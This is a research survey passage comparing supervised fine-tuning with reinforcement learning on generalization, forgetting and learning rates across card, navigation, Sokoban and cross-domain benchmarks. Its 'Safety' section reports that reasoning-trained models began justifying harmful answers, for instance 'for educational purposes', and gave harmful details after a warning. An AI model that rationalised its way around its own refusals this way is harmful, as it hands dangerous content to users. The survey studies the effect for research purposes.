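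In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through a city, choosing one action at each step. During training, it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "north" or "southwest". In the altered version, the prompt allows only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both tasks have a text-only version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first used SFT to teach Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, to answer in the right format. From that checkpoint, they continued training with either more SFT or RL, with all the weights trainable and the same amount of computation for each method. The table shows percentage accuracy under the altered rules. For GeneralPoints, this is the share of hands solved within five attempts, and for V-IRL, the share of individual steps that were correct.

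| Task | Shared starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT lowered accuracy in all four cases, while RL raised it in all four. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is hard to explain as a loss of navigation skill, because the altered task barely requires any. In one example, the directions begin "First, turn right to face northwest." That sentence contains both the correct action under the old rules, "northwest", and the correct action under the new ones, "right". The fine-tuned model answered "northwest", which the prompt had not listed as an option.

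Accuracy fell almost to zero even though walking forward is the same action under both sets of rules. The example routes all begin with a turn, and a run ends if the model fails the same step twice, so a model that always names compass directions would rarely reach a forward step.

The GeneralPoints test may be flawed. In the altered prompts that Chu and colleagues print, the task description gives the new card values, but the answer template still has a line saying that face cards count as 10. If the prompts used in the test contained the same line, the model received two contradictory rules, one of which it had been trained on.

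These falls are all measured from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT, not from the original pre-trained model. Without that first round, Llama wrote long, unstructured replies, and RL runs never improved. The results therefore show that *more* fine-tuning lowered accuracy below that checkpoint's, but they don't show that a fine-tuned model does worse on GeneralPoints than the original Llama, which might well have scored near zero because of the format of its replies, as LLaVA did on VQAv2.

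Chu and colleagues concluded that the failure comes from SFT itself and not from the data, because accuracy under the altered rule still fell in an extra run whose training examples included mistakes and corrections instead of only perfect answers. But that run did not vary the rules in the training examples, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on many different rules would fail in the same way.

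### New instructions, old game

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They kept GeneralPoints but replaced V-IRL with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time they renamed the moves in the prompt, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. In GeneralPoints, they trained with face cards worth 10 and tested with several other values.

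The failure reappeared. Accuracy under new rules typically rose briefly during SFT and then collapsed to near zero, except for Qwen on GeneralPoints. Lin and colleagues also counted how many answers were valid under the new rules, whether or not they solved the puzzle. For example, a Sokoban answer was valid if it used one of the numbers the prompt allowed. Validity started high and dropped quickly in the three cases where accuracy collapsed. So the models could follow the new instructions early in training but stopped doing so as it continued.

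To find out what the models were doing instead, Lin and colleagues built what they call fake environments. The prompt states the new rule, but the program scores the answer by the old one. A model that follows its instructions should fail this test, while one that ignores them and plays the old game should do about as well as it did in training. These are success rates in per cent, with numbered moves as the new rule in Sokoban and face cards worth 5 in GeneralPoints:

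| Task | Model | Old rule | New rule | New rule in the prompt, old rule in the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Qwen | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| Sokoban | Llama | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| GeneralPoints | Llama | 71 | 0 | 68 |
| GeneralPoints | Qwen | 61 | 23 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the models played the old game almost as well as ever, so a loss of puzzle-solving skill does not explain their score of zero under the new rule. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the rule being identical in every training prompt, which let the model reduce its training loss without using that part of the text. It learned to respond only to what varied, such as the cards or the position of the boxes.

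On GeneralPoints, Qwen almost never played by the old card values, yet it solved far fewer hands when face cards were worth 5 than when they were worth 10, so this result needs a different explanation.

A fixed prompt can't be the whole cause, either, because Chu and colleagues' RL models also trained on a single rule and improved under the altered one. One difference is that SFT keeps training the model to reproduce the exact wording of the given answers. RL rewards any attempt that works, so it does less to make the model certain of one particular form.

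### Varied rules and worked reasoning

If the model ignores the rule because the rule never changes, varying the rule may help. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words and told the model which word meant which move. In GeneralPoints, they varied the values of the face cards, for example by making all three worth 8, or by making the jack worth 7, the queen 8 and the king 9.

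They also tried training on chain-of-thought examples, whose answers include the steps that lead to the solution. The table gives Llama's success rates on GeneralPoints, in per cent.

| Training | Face cards 10 (old rule) | Face cards 5 | Face cards 12 | Jack 11, queen 12, king 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
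| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 83 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 72 | 76 | 37 |

Varied rules raised the score from 0% to 64% when face cards were worth 5, but only to 6% under the rule that Chu and colleagues had used. Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported is therefore too strong for GeneralPoints. Their scores suggest that Chu and colleagues' altered rule combines two difficulties. The model has to notice the new values and calculate with cards worth more than 10, which it never saw in training. Varied rules help with the first but hardly at all with the second.

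Worked reasoning raised the score under that rule to 86%, even though training used only one fixed rule. A model that writes out its reasoning can try several combinations before giving an equation, instead of having to find it on the first attempt. The written steps may also make the model more likely to use the card values in the prompt.

In Sokoban, the relative effects of the two remedies were different. With numbered moves, Llama scored 91% after training on varied rules with answers only, but 43% after training on worked reasoning with fixed rules. The second model also scored 32% in the fake environment, so it was still following the original rules part of the time. Training with both remedies gave 95%. On the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and a second box, varied rules alone made little difference (12%, compared with 8% for plain SFT), but both remedies together gave 30%.

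Lin and colleagues also tried penalizing the distance between the weights and their original values, much as Nam and colleagues had done with CLIP. The strongest penalty raised Llama's score with numbered moves from 0% to 62%, but lowered its score on ordinary Sokoban from 92% to 77%. On GeneralPoints, Llama's best score with any penalty was 18% when face cards were worth 5, and the penalty that produced it halved Llama's score under the old rule.

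These results refute the idea that SFT always produces memorization, but they are weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B with RL on each task, then trained the SFT models on the worked reasoning from its correct solutions. The RL baseline was also weak in places. It reached only 43% for Llama on ordinary Sokoban, so beating it there is weak evidence for SFT. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint partly by its scores on the altered tests, the practice that Si and colleagues criticise in work on VQA-CP.

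The two teams' RL results also differ widely. Under the same altered card rule, RL reached 15% in Chu and colleagues' experiment and 76% in Lin and colleagues', where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The experiments used different Llama models and differed in other details, but whether the model reasons in writing may matter more for this test than the choice between SFT and RL.

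A related dispute is about transfer from mathematics to other subjects. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT can match RL on this transfer when it trains on as many sampled answers as RL does.

### The early peak

Lin and colleagues saw accuracy under new rules rise and then collapse. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked this pattern in more detail by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on the original card rule and testing them under the altered one at many points during SFT. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, gives the main scores. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of hands out of 234, shown in brackets.

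| Model | Best early checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.5% (41) | 9.0% (21) | 15.4% (36) |
| Qwen | 19.7% (46) | 17.1% (40) | 19.7% (46) |

Llama's accuracy under the altered rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then fell by about half, while its accuracy under the original rule kept rising. RL then recovered most of the loss but did not raise accuracy above the early peak. Jin and colleagues found the same sequence on a navigation task and on a third task, where they trained the models to compute the rank of a matrix and tested them on determinants.

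Llama's loss of 20 hands is probably real, but Qwen's loss of 6 could easily be chance, especially since the researchers picked the best early checkpoint by its score on the altered test. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the peak score, which puts RL at a disadvantage in the comparison.

A second experiment with Qwen shows how much depends on when RL begins. Jin and colleagues started a separate RL run from each of 16 SFT checkpoints. Six of them are shown here, with accuracies in per cent:

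| SFT checkpoint | Original rule, before RL | Altered rule, before RL | Altered rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

RL raised accuracy under the altered rule from every checkpoint between 400 and 1,100 and lowered it from every other one. Jin and colleagues' explanation is that RL needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from, so it learns little when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The best score after RL only equalled the score at checkpoint 100. SFT's decline was also less steady here than in the Llama run, since accuracy was back at 17.9% by checkpoint 1,300.

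So the claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes depends partly on when one stops SFT. If Chu and colleagues had compared RL with the SFT checkpoint that did best on the altered task, instead of the last one, RL's advantage would probably have been smaller or absent. But that checkpoint is hard to find in practice. The loss on the original task keeps falling after accuracy on the altered task has peaked, so only a test on altered data can reveal the peak. Similarly, ImageNet accuracy didn't reveal that a high learning rate was damaging CLIP.

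Not every model peaks early. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe another team's finding that OOD performance first fell during SFT and then recovered. They suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. In robot control, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model whose SFT was stopped early beat the published SFT score but stayed clearly below RL on both familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

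### Was the skill lost or the instruction ignored?

For Sokoban, and for Llama on GeneralPoints, the tests in fake environments show that the models kept the skill but ignored the instruction. The same is very likely true of text-only V-IRL, because the altered version requires so little, but nobody has run the fake-environment test there.

The early peak in GeneralPoints is harder to classify because several things change at once. At Llama's tenth checkpoint, 80% of its attempts had an illegal format and it solved nothing under the altered rule. By checkpoint 50, the format was almost always right and it solved 12%. Jin and colleagues think that from then until the peak, the model got worse at giving face cards their new values but better at arithmetic, so it solved more hands overall. Their error counts don't clearly support this, since the share of attempts with wrong numbers was 4.3%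 at checkpoint 50 and 3.8% at checkpoint 140. Later in training, the model may have mostly followed the old rule, as happened in Lin and colleagues' runs.

Ignored instructions can't explain every loss, because Chu and colleagues also ran tests in which only the images changed and the rules stayed the same. More SFT on black cards lowered accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 13.7%, while RL on black cards raised it to 41.2%. SFT also made the model worse at recognizing the cards, which looks like a lost skill. However, SFT worked badly on this task even with familiar cards, never getting much above 30% accuracy at any learning rate they tried, so the loss may be due to poor training rather than the change in card color.

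The matching test for V-IRL provides little evidence about SFT's effect. After training in New York, the models had to complete 18 routes in nine cities. SFT lowered the success rate from 16.7% to 11.1%, a difference of one route. RL raised it to 77.8%, or 14 routes.

In an intermediate case, a model repeats the new rule correctly but does not apply it. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes an example from an SFT model that uses software tools. A ticket tool returned a discounted price of 18.8, and the discount factor had changed from 0.2 to 0.1. The model stated the new factor but wrote "18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0". The correct answer is 188; the old factor would give 94.

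Even when the skill survives, the model may need more training to use it again. Chu and colleagues started RL from a V-IRL checkpoint whose accuracy under the altered rules had already fallen below 1%, and that accuracy never recovered. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), which used a small trained add-on instead of changing all the weights, did find a recovery. A model that had learned to reason through mathematics problems lost much of its accuracy after later instruction tuning. A single training update on correct solutions to new problems raised its score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

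## Does fine-tuning a language model in one domain lower its scores in others?

Fine-tuning in one domain often lowers a language model's scores in others, especially if the model could already follow instructions well. In a comparison of 19 fine-tuned models with their originals, scores on general tests fell by 33.2 points on average. But scores can also rise, as they did for one model that gained 19 points on science questions and 18 on programming after long training on good mathematics solutions.

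These experiments change the subject of the test, whereas the card games and walking routes kept the task and changed its rules.

### Nineteen models and their parents

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models, each with its parent, the same model before fine-tuning. Sixteen were popular models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Eight of these specialise in mathematics and eight in coding. The researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of a meal from an English description.

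The models did learn their specialities. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 20.1% to 55.5%. The nutrition models' average error roughly halved. But all eleven general scores fell:

| Speciality | General ability tested | Parent | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following instructions about the reply (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 | −18.6 |
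| Mathematics | Following format rules while solving a problem (MathIF) | 50.1 | 21.3 | −28.8 |
| Mathematics | Simple mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 90.6 | 50.2 | −40.4 |
| Coding | Following instructions about the reply (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 | −29.9 |
| Coding | Putting exactly three comment lines in a program | 31.5 | 19.1 | −12.4 |
| Coding | Questions about an English text (SQuAD2.0) | 86.1 | 62.5 | −23.6 |
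| Coding | Questions about a French text (FQuAD2.0) | 81.0 | 66.2 | −14.8 |
| Coding | A conversation about a text (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 | −33.7 |
| Coding | Planning (ACPBench) | 77.0 | 65.9 | −11.1 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | −75.4 |
| Nutrition | Noticing that a message isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | −76.2 |

The 33.2-point loss is the unweighted average of these eleven changes. Without the two nutrition rows, which cover only three models, the average loss is 23.7 points.

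One of the nutrition models replied to the message "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. All their training examples were meal descriptions in English, so the models could learn the task without taking into account whether a message was about food or what language it was in. Models trained on a single set of card values or moves ignored the rules in their prompts for much the same reason.

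Several of the other tests also measure the form of a reply. IFEval counts a reply as correct only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt. In MathIF, one model solved a polynomial problem correctly but broke a rule to use only lowercase letters by writing "R" for the remainder. The drop on MGSM is also unlikely to reflect weaker mathematical skill, because the same models improved by 45 points on AIME, which has far harder problems. Tang and colleagues call the MGSM score "answer-prefix accuracy", which suggests a correct number gets no credit without the expected words in front of it.

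The losses on reading tests are harder to explain. One coding model, OCR-Nemotron-1.1-14B, gained 41.8 points on LiveCodeBench and lost 73.4 on CoQA. A model seems unlikely to lose the ability to read a short text and still understand programming problems, so a change in how it replies may account for much of this loss too. The distinction may not matter to a user who gets no answer either way, but a change in reply style should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

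To remedy the loss, Tang and colleagues give the fine-tuned model's reply to the parent, which then writes the final answer. This kept AIME accuracy at 53.8% and brought the mathematics models' IFEval score back to 69.8%. The parent's weights never change, so the recovery isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model still has the lost abilities.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found losses. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* fine-tuned models on synthetic school mathematics and on medical calculations, then tested them on general knowledge, number puzzles and programming. Standard supervised fine-tuning lowered performance by over 53%. The paper's method, which moves the model's predictions towards those of an ordinary fine-tuned model in small steps, cut the drop to under 5% and kept nearly all of the gain on the new task, so most of the loss was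 avoidable.

How much fine-tuning changes a score may be partly predictable in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned three models on 817 mathematics examples and compared their scores before and after in the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Before fine-tuning, they identified the internal features that changed most when they added worked mathematics solutions to the model's prompt. Scores tended to change more in subjects that depended more on those features, with a correlation above 0.7 for all three models.

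Wang and colleagues' models and at least some of Tang and colleagues' parent models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had already been trained to follow instructions. Such models are already good at answering in the form a user asks for, and narrow fine-tuning can easily disrupt this ability.

### Scores that dip and then recover

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, instead started from base models, which have had pre-training but no instruction tuning. They trained these on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Each solution has a long passage of reasoning followed by a step-by-step summary. They kept only solutions whose final answers a program had marked correct.

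They first trained Qwen3-14B for one pass through the data. Its mathematics scores rose a lot, its science and programming scores rose only a little, and its IFEval score fell. This matches earlier reports that SFT on mathematics transfers poorly to other subjects.

They then trained for eight passes and tested the model along the way. Scores in other domains typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. If they had stopped early, they would have concluded that fine-tuning on mathematics hurts other abilities.

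Changes in reply length may help explain the dip. Replies became much longer early in training and then gradually shorter, and the longest replies tended to come with the lowest scores. Early on, the model often kept exploring ideas that led nowhere. Later it checked its own work more and reached correct answers in fewer steps. Some early replies may also have hit the 32,768-token limit before giving an answer, which would lower the score even if the model knew how to solve the problem.

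This is the reverse of the early peak in the card game, where the answers were short and the rule never changed. Long reasoning is harder to learn, and a model that has only partly learned it may do worse than one that has not learned it at all.

### The quality of the solutions

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on three other sets of about 20,000 examples. The first keeps only the summaries from the same solutions, without the long reasoning. The second uses the same problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. These solutions are usually short and sometimes skip steps. The third replaces mathematics with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and includes long reasoning from Qwen3-32B.

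| Training data | MATH500 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, summaries only | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
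| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Fine-tuning on the NuminaMath solutions lowered every score in the table, including mathematics, so the model didn't gain a special skill in exchange for general ability. Fine-tuning on the summaries, which cover the same problems and also lack long reasoning, raised every score, so the subject of the training data can't have caused the losses.

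Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, which is probably part of the reason. But people wrote one set, while a larger model from the same Qwen3 family wrote the other, and that model's style is likely to be closer to what Qwen3-14B would write anyway. A model can learn from familiar text with smaller changes to its predictions.

The Countdown results are the clearest evidence that a way of solving problems can transfer between subjects. The game involves no science or programming, yet training on it raised GPQA-Diamond scores by 9 points and LiveCodeBench scores by 6. It also raised MATH500 scores more than training on the mathematics summaries did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picks up general habits such as trying an idea, checking it and backtracking.

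Some of the gains may come from learning to give answers in a usable format. InternLM2.5-20B, another base model in the study, scored 20.9% on GPQA-Diamond before training, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Its rise to 41.4% probably comes partly from better formatting. Qwen3-14B's starting scores are too high for better formatting to explain most of its gains.

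### Weaker models and longer training

The recovery depends on the model. Qwen3-8B improved by 8.8 points on GPQA-Diamond but only 1.9 on LiveCodeBench. InternLM2.5-20B ended 4.2 points below its starting IFEval score. Ren and colleagues also compared four sizes of Qwen3. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models recovered but gained less than the 14-billion model, and the 1.7-billion model gained very little or got worse on every benchmark. The smaller models also kept writing long replies throughout training. They seem to have copied the length of the reasoning without learning to use the reasoning itself.

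The number of passes also matters, as a test with a fixed number of weight updates shows. Each of these runs made 640 updates to Qwen3-14B:

| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |

The last two runs processed the same amount of text, but training on 2,500 solutions eight times worked much better than training on 20,000 solutions once. The single pass left the model's IFEval score 4.4 points below the base model's.

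Sixteen passes over the data did no harm when the learning rate gradually fell towards zero. With a constant learning rate, some scores outside mathematics began to drop late in training. When that rate was doubled, scores dropped broadly, including in mathematics, and replies grew longer again. Ren and colleagues conclude that in their setting stopping too early is a bigger risk than training for too long. This seems right, but it may not hold for shorter answers or less varied data.

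They repeated the main experiment with a different model writing the solutions, with programming problems instead of mathematics, and with base models from two more families. The results were broadly similar, although one of the new models, Gemma3-27B, followed a less regular path.

### Safety

Training on long mathematical reasoning made all three of Ren and colleagues' main models more likely to answer harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated the models' replies to HEx-PHI, a set of such requests, for harmfulness. The share of replies with the worst rating rose substantially after training on long reasoning and much less after training on the summaries alone. The two training sets have the same problems and final solutions, so the mathematics itself can't explain the difference.

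Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards they tended to begin with a warning, justify helping (for example, because the request might be "for educational purposes") and then give harmful details with caveats. A program that searches for such justifications found them in 67.3% of replies from models trained on long reasoning, 31.0% from those trained on summaries and 6.3% from the base model. Some of this increase may be due to length, because longer replies give the program more text to search.

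Ren and colleagues suspect that the gains and the decline in safety have the same cause. A model that has learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles may also look for ways around its own refusals. They haven't tested this directly. Whatever the cause, higher scores in science and programming don't show that fine-tuning left the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

### Giving SFT as much data as RL

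The amount of data is another possible reason for poor transfer. RL typically trains on several attempts at each problem, while SFT often trains on one solution, so Hou and colleagues compared the two methods with matched amounts of data.

They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems. Their RL run sampled eight attempts per problem. For SFT, they used solutions from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the RL-trained model. They started with one correct solution for each problem where they could get one, then built larger sets. The largest matched the RL run's total number of attempts and has 138,264 solutions, of which 98,641 reach a wrong answer. The scores below are averages over twelve tests outside mathematics. The base model scored 33.8 and the RL model 43.8.

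| SFT data | Solutions from Qwen3-14B | Solutions from the RL model |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| As many solutions as RL used | 36.7 | 43.7 |

With matched data, SFT on the RL model's solutions did as well as RL. A mixture with 10% of its solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and no training runs were repeated, so the difference from RL's 43.8 is too small to show that SFT is better. Results were similar for a second base model, Qwen3-8B.

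However, SFT closed the gap only by copying a model that had already gone through RL. With the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B, it stayed 7 points behind. The experiment shows that the SFT objective *can* produce a model that transfers well, but it doesn't offer a way to skip RL. (Ren and colleagues, who used solutions from Qwen3-32B, did find that SFT beat RL on five reasoning tests with the same problems and number of updates, though without matching the total computation.)

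The weaker source worked better, which is a little surprising. The RL model started from the same weights as the model being fine-tuned, so its solutions are closer to what that model would write. This supports the suspicion that the summaries differed from the NuminaMath solutions in familiarity as well as quality.

Adding wrong solutions also did no harm. The average was 43.7 with the wrong solutions and 43.4 when Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of them with correct ones. Two language models graded a sample and judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of the wrong solutions. So a "low-quality" solution in this experiment is often a good one with a mistake near the end, unlike a solution with missing steps.

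### How much of the gap is answer format?

The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, while random guessing would give about 10%. The same model solved 88.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so its MMLU-Pro score probably understates its ability in the subjects tested.

The fine-tuned models' scores strengthen the case for a format problem. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the MMLU-Pro score was 1.1%. A model that picked letters at random would score much higher, so lack of knowledge can't explain this result. The marking program probably found no valid answer in most replies. Hou and colleagues also used a chat template, which lays out the prompt as a conversation between a user and an assistant and may not suit a base model.

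This matters a great deal for the averages. The RL model scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, a gain of 36.5 points. Together with MMLU-Pro+ (a variant of the same test), BIG-Bench Hard and ACPBench, it accounts for almost 90% of RL's total gain over the base model. On the other eight tests, the average changes from the base model were small:

| Training | All twelve tests | The eight others |
|---|---|---|
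| RL | +10.0 | +1.7 |
| SFT, one solution per problem from the RL model | +4.9 | −0.1 |
| SFT, one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B | +1.1 | −1.3 |

The three methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the effects in the second are much smaller. MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ account for about three quarters of the gap between RL and SFT on the RL model's solutions. RL may well have taught the model to end its reply with a clear answer letter, which is useful but much narrower than general reasoning. More SFT data could close the gap by teaching the same habit.

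Hou and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that larger datasets include more of the rare methods for solving problems. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. Larger training sets covered more of the rare ones, and models trained on them used those methods more often on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers removed solutions with rare methods from the training data, the number of correct MMLU-Pro replies that used such methods fell from 108 to 40.

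That is good evidence that the training data affects which methods a model uses. But the number of correct replies also depends on whether the marking program can read the answer, so this count can't rule out the format explanation. Scoring the same replies with a more tolerant program would help to distinguish the two explanations, as it did for LLaVA's answers about images.

Hou and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of computation, training on more distinct solutions worked better than making more passes over fewer solutions. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that eight passes over a small set beat one pass over a large one. Both results are consistent with the idea that repetition helps and that varied solutions to the same problem help more than identical ones. Hou and colleagues' full dataset has about eight solutions for each problem, so even a single pass returns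 to each problem many times. Ren and colleagues' best run used both more examples and eight passes.

### Learning rate

For instruction-tuned models, a lower learning rate can prevent much of the loss. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three small models on MedCalc, which has about 10,100 training examples. Each one gives a note about a patient and asks for a calculation, such as a risk score. General ability is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test. (This team is not the one behind the Sokoban experiments, whose first author is also named Lin.)

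| Model | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

The higher learning rate raised the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but lowered general-ability scores by 31 points. For Gemma3-4B, the higher rate gave worse scores on both. CLIP showed the same pattern on ImageNet.

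Lin, Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss. Let Δ be the improvement on the new task, measured by how much better the model predicts its text, and let λ be the size of each step. Under their assumptions, the loss on text that the model already predicted well is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so even tiny steps don't guarantee zero loss. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the real loss may be far below it.

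Hard tokens are those to which the model gives a low probability, such as the number in a conversion factor for a drug dose in one MedCalc solution. If examples contain an average of s hard tokens, the largest step that keeps the loss within a chosen limit is proportional to 1/√s, so four times as many hard tokens would halve that step.

Results on a second task, judging how well a product matches a shopper's search, fit this pattern. When the training answers included reasoning, the lower learning rate, 10⁻⁶, worked best. When they contained only a label, which leaves far fewer tokens to learn, 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as well.

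Lin, Wang and colleagues also suggest a remedy, which is to multiply each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model gives the token and τ sets the strength of the effect. With τ = 1, a token with probability 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with probability 0.01 keeps only 1%. At the higher learning rate, this raised the general ability score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8 to 54.2. That is a good trade-off, but using the lower learning rate preserved much more general ability. At the higher rate, a penalty on the distance from the model's original weights raised the general score only to 39.5.

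### When a low rate teaches nothing

A low learning rate is useful only if the model still learns the task. The model failed to do so at a low learning rate in an experiment from *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on between 16 and 256 examples to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. They measured forgetting with factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

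At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the model learned to label words, but its accuracy on the factual questions fell to zero. It labelled the words in other instructions instead of following them, much as the nutrition models treated every message as a meal. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, it learned the task poorly and still forgot a lot. At 10⁻⁴, it avoided severe forgetting but did not learn the task.

Bohnet and colleagues' "low" learning rate is 100 times the one that worked for Lin, Wang and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The total change to a model also depends on the number of steps, and MedCalc has at least 40 times as many examples. The tasks differ too, and the same rate can have different effects with different training software. Bohnet and colleagues tried only three rates and report single runs. They acknowledge that some setting might teach the task without severe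 forgetting.

LoRA did better in the same experiment, learning to label words from 64 examples while accuracy on the factual questions stayed stable. But with 512 or more examples, LoRA also lost much of its accuracy on those questions. The task hardly required training, because the original model already labelled 89.4% of words correctly with 128 examples in its prompt.

Ren and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the advice to use a low learning rate. They trained at 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate that did so much damage on MedCalc, and most scores in other domains rose. In their single-pass runs, a smaller rate weakened transfer to other domains.

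The starting model is one likely reason for the difference. Ren and colleagues' base models had not learned to follow instructions or reason at length, so fine-tuning could add these skills and had fewer existing ones to damage, as with CLIP on satellite images. Their data also covers a way of reasoning that is useful in many subjects, while MedCalc covers a narrow set of medical formulas. A model with 14 billion weights may also have more room for new skills than one with 3 or 4 billion. Fine-tuning the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same data, at several learning rates, would show how much of the difference comes from the starting model.

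## Does it matter whether pre-training already included the target task?

Pre-training on the target task probably makes fine-tuning less likely to lower OOD accuracy, but the best evidence comes from very small models. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) varied how much they trained a model on a counting task before fine-tuning it. More of this training led to higher OOD accuracy after fine-tuning and less forgetting. In large models that already knew the task, fine-tuning has raised OOD accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, and no experiment seems to have varied their pre-training to find out why.

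There are reasons to expect either result. A model that practised the task should have high zero-shot accuracy, so by the headroom account it has more to lose. But it should also need less correction. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, each training example pushes that answer's score up in proportion to 1 − p. At p = 0.05 the push is 19 times as strong as at p = 0.95, so a model that already does the task well should change less. (Optimisers such as AdamW weaken this effect, because they take larger steps relative to the gradient when gradients are small.)

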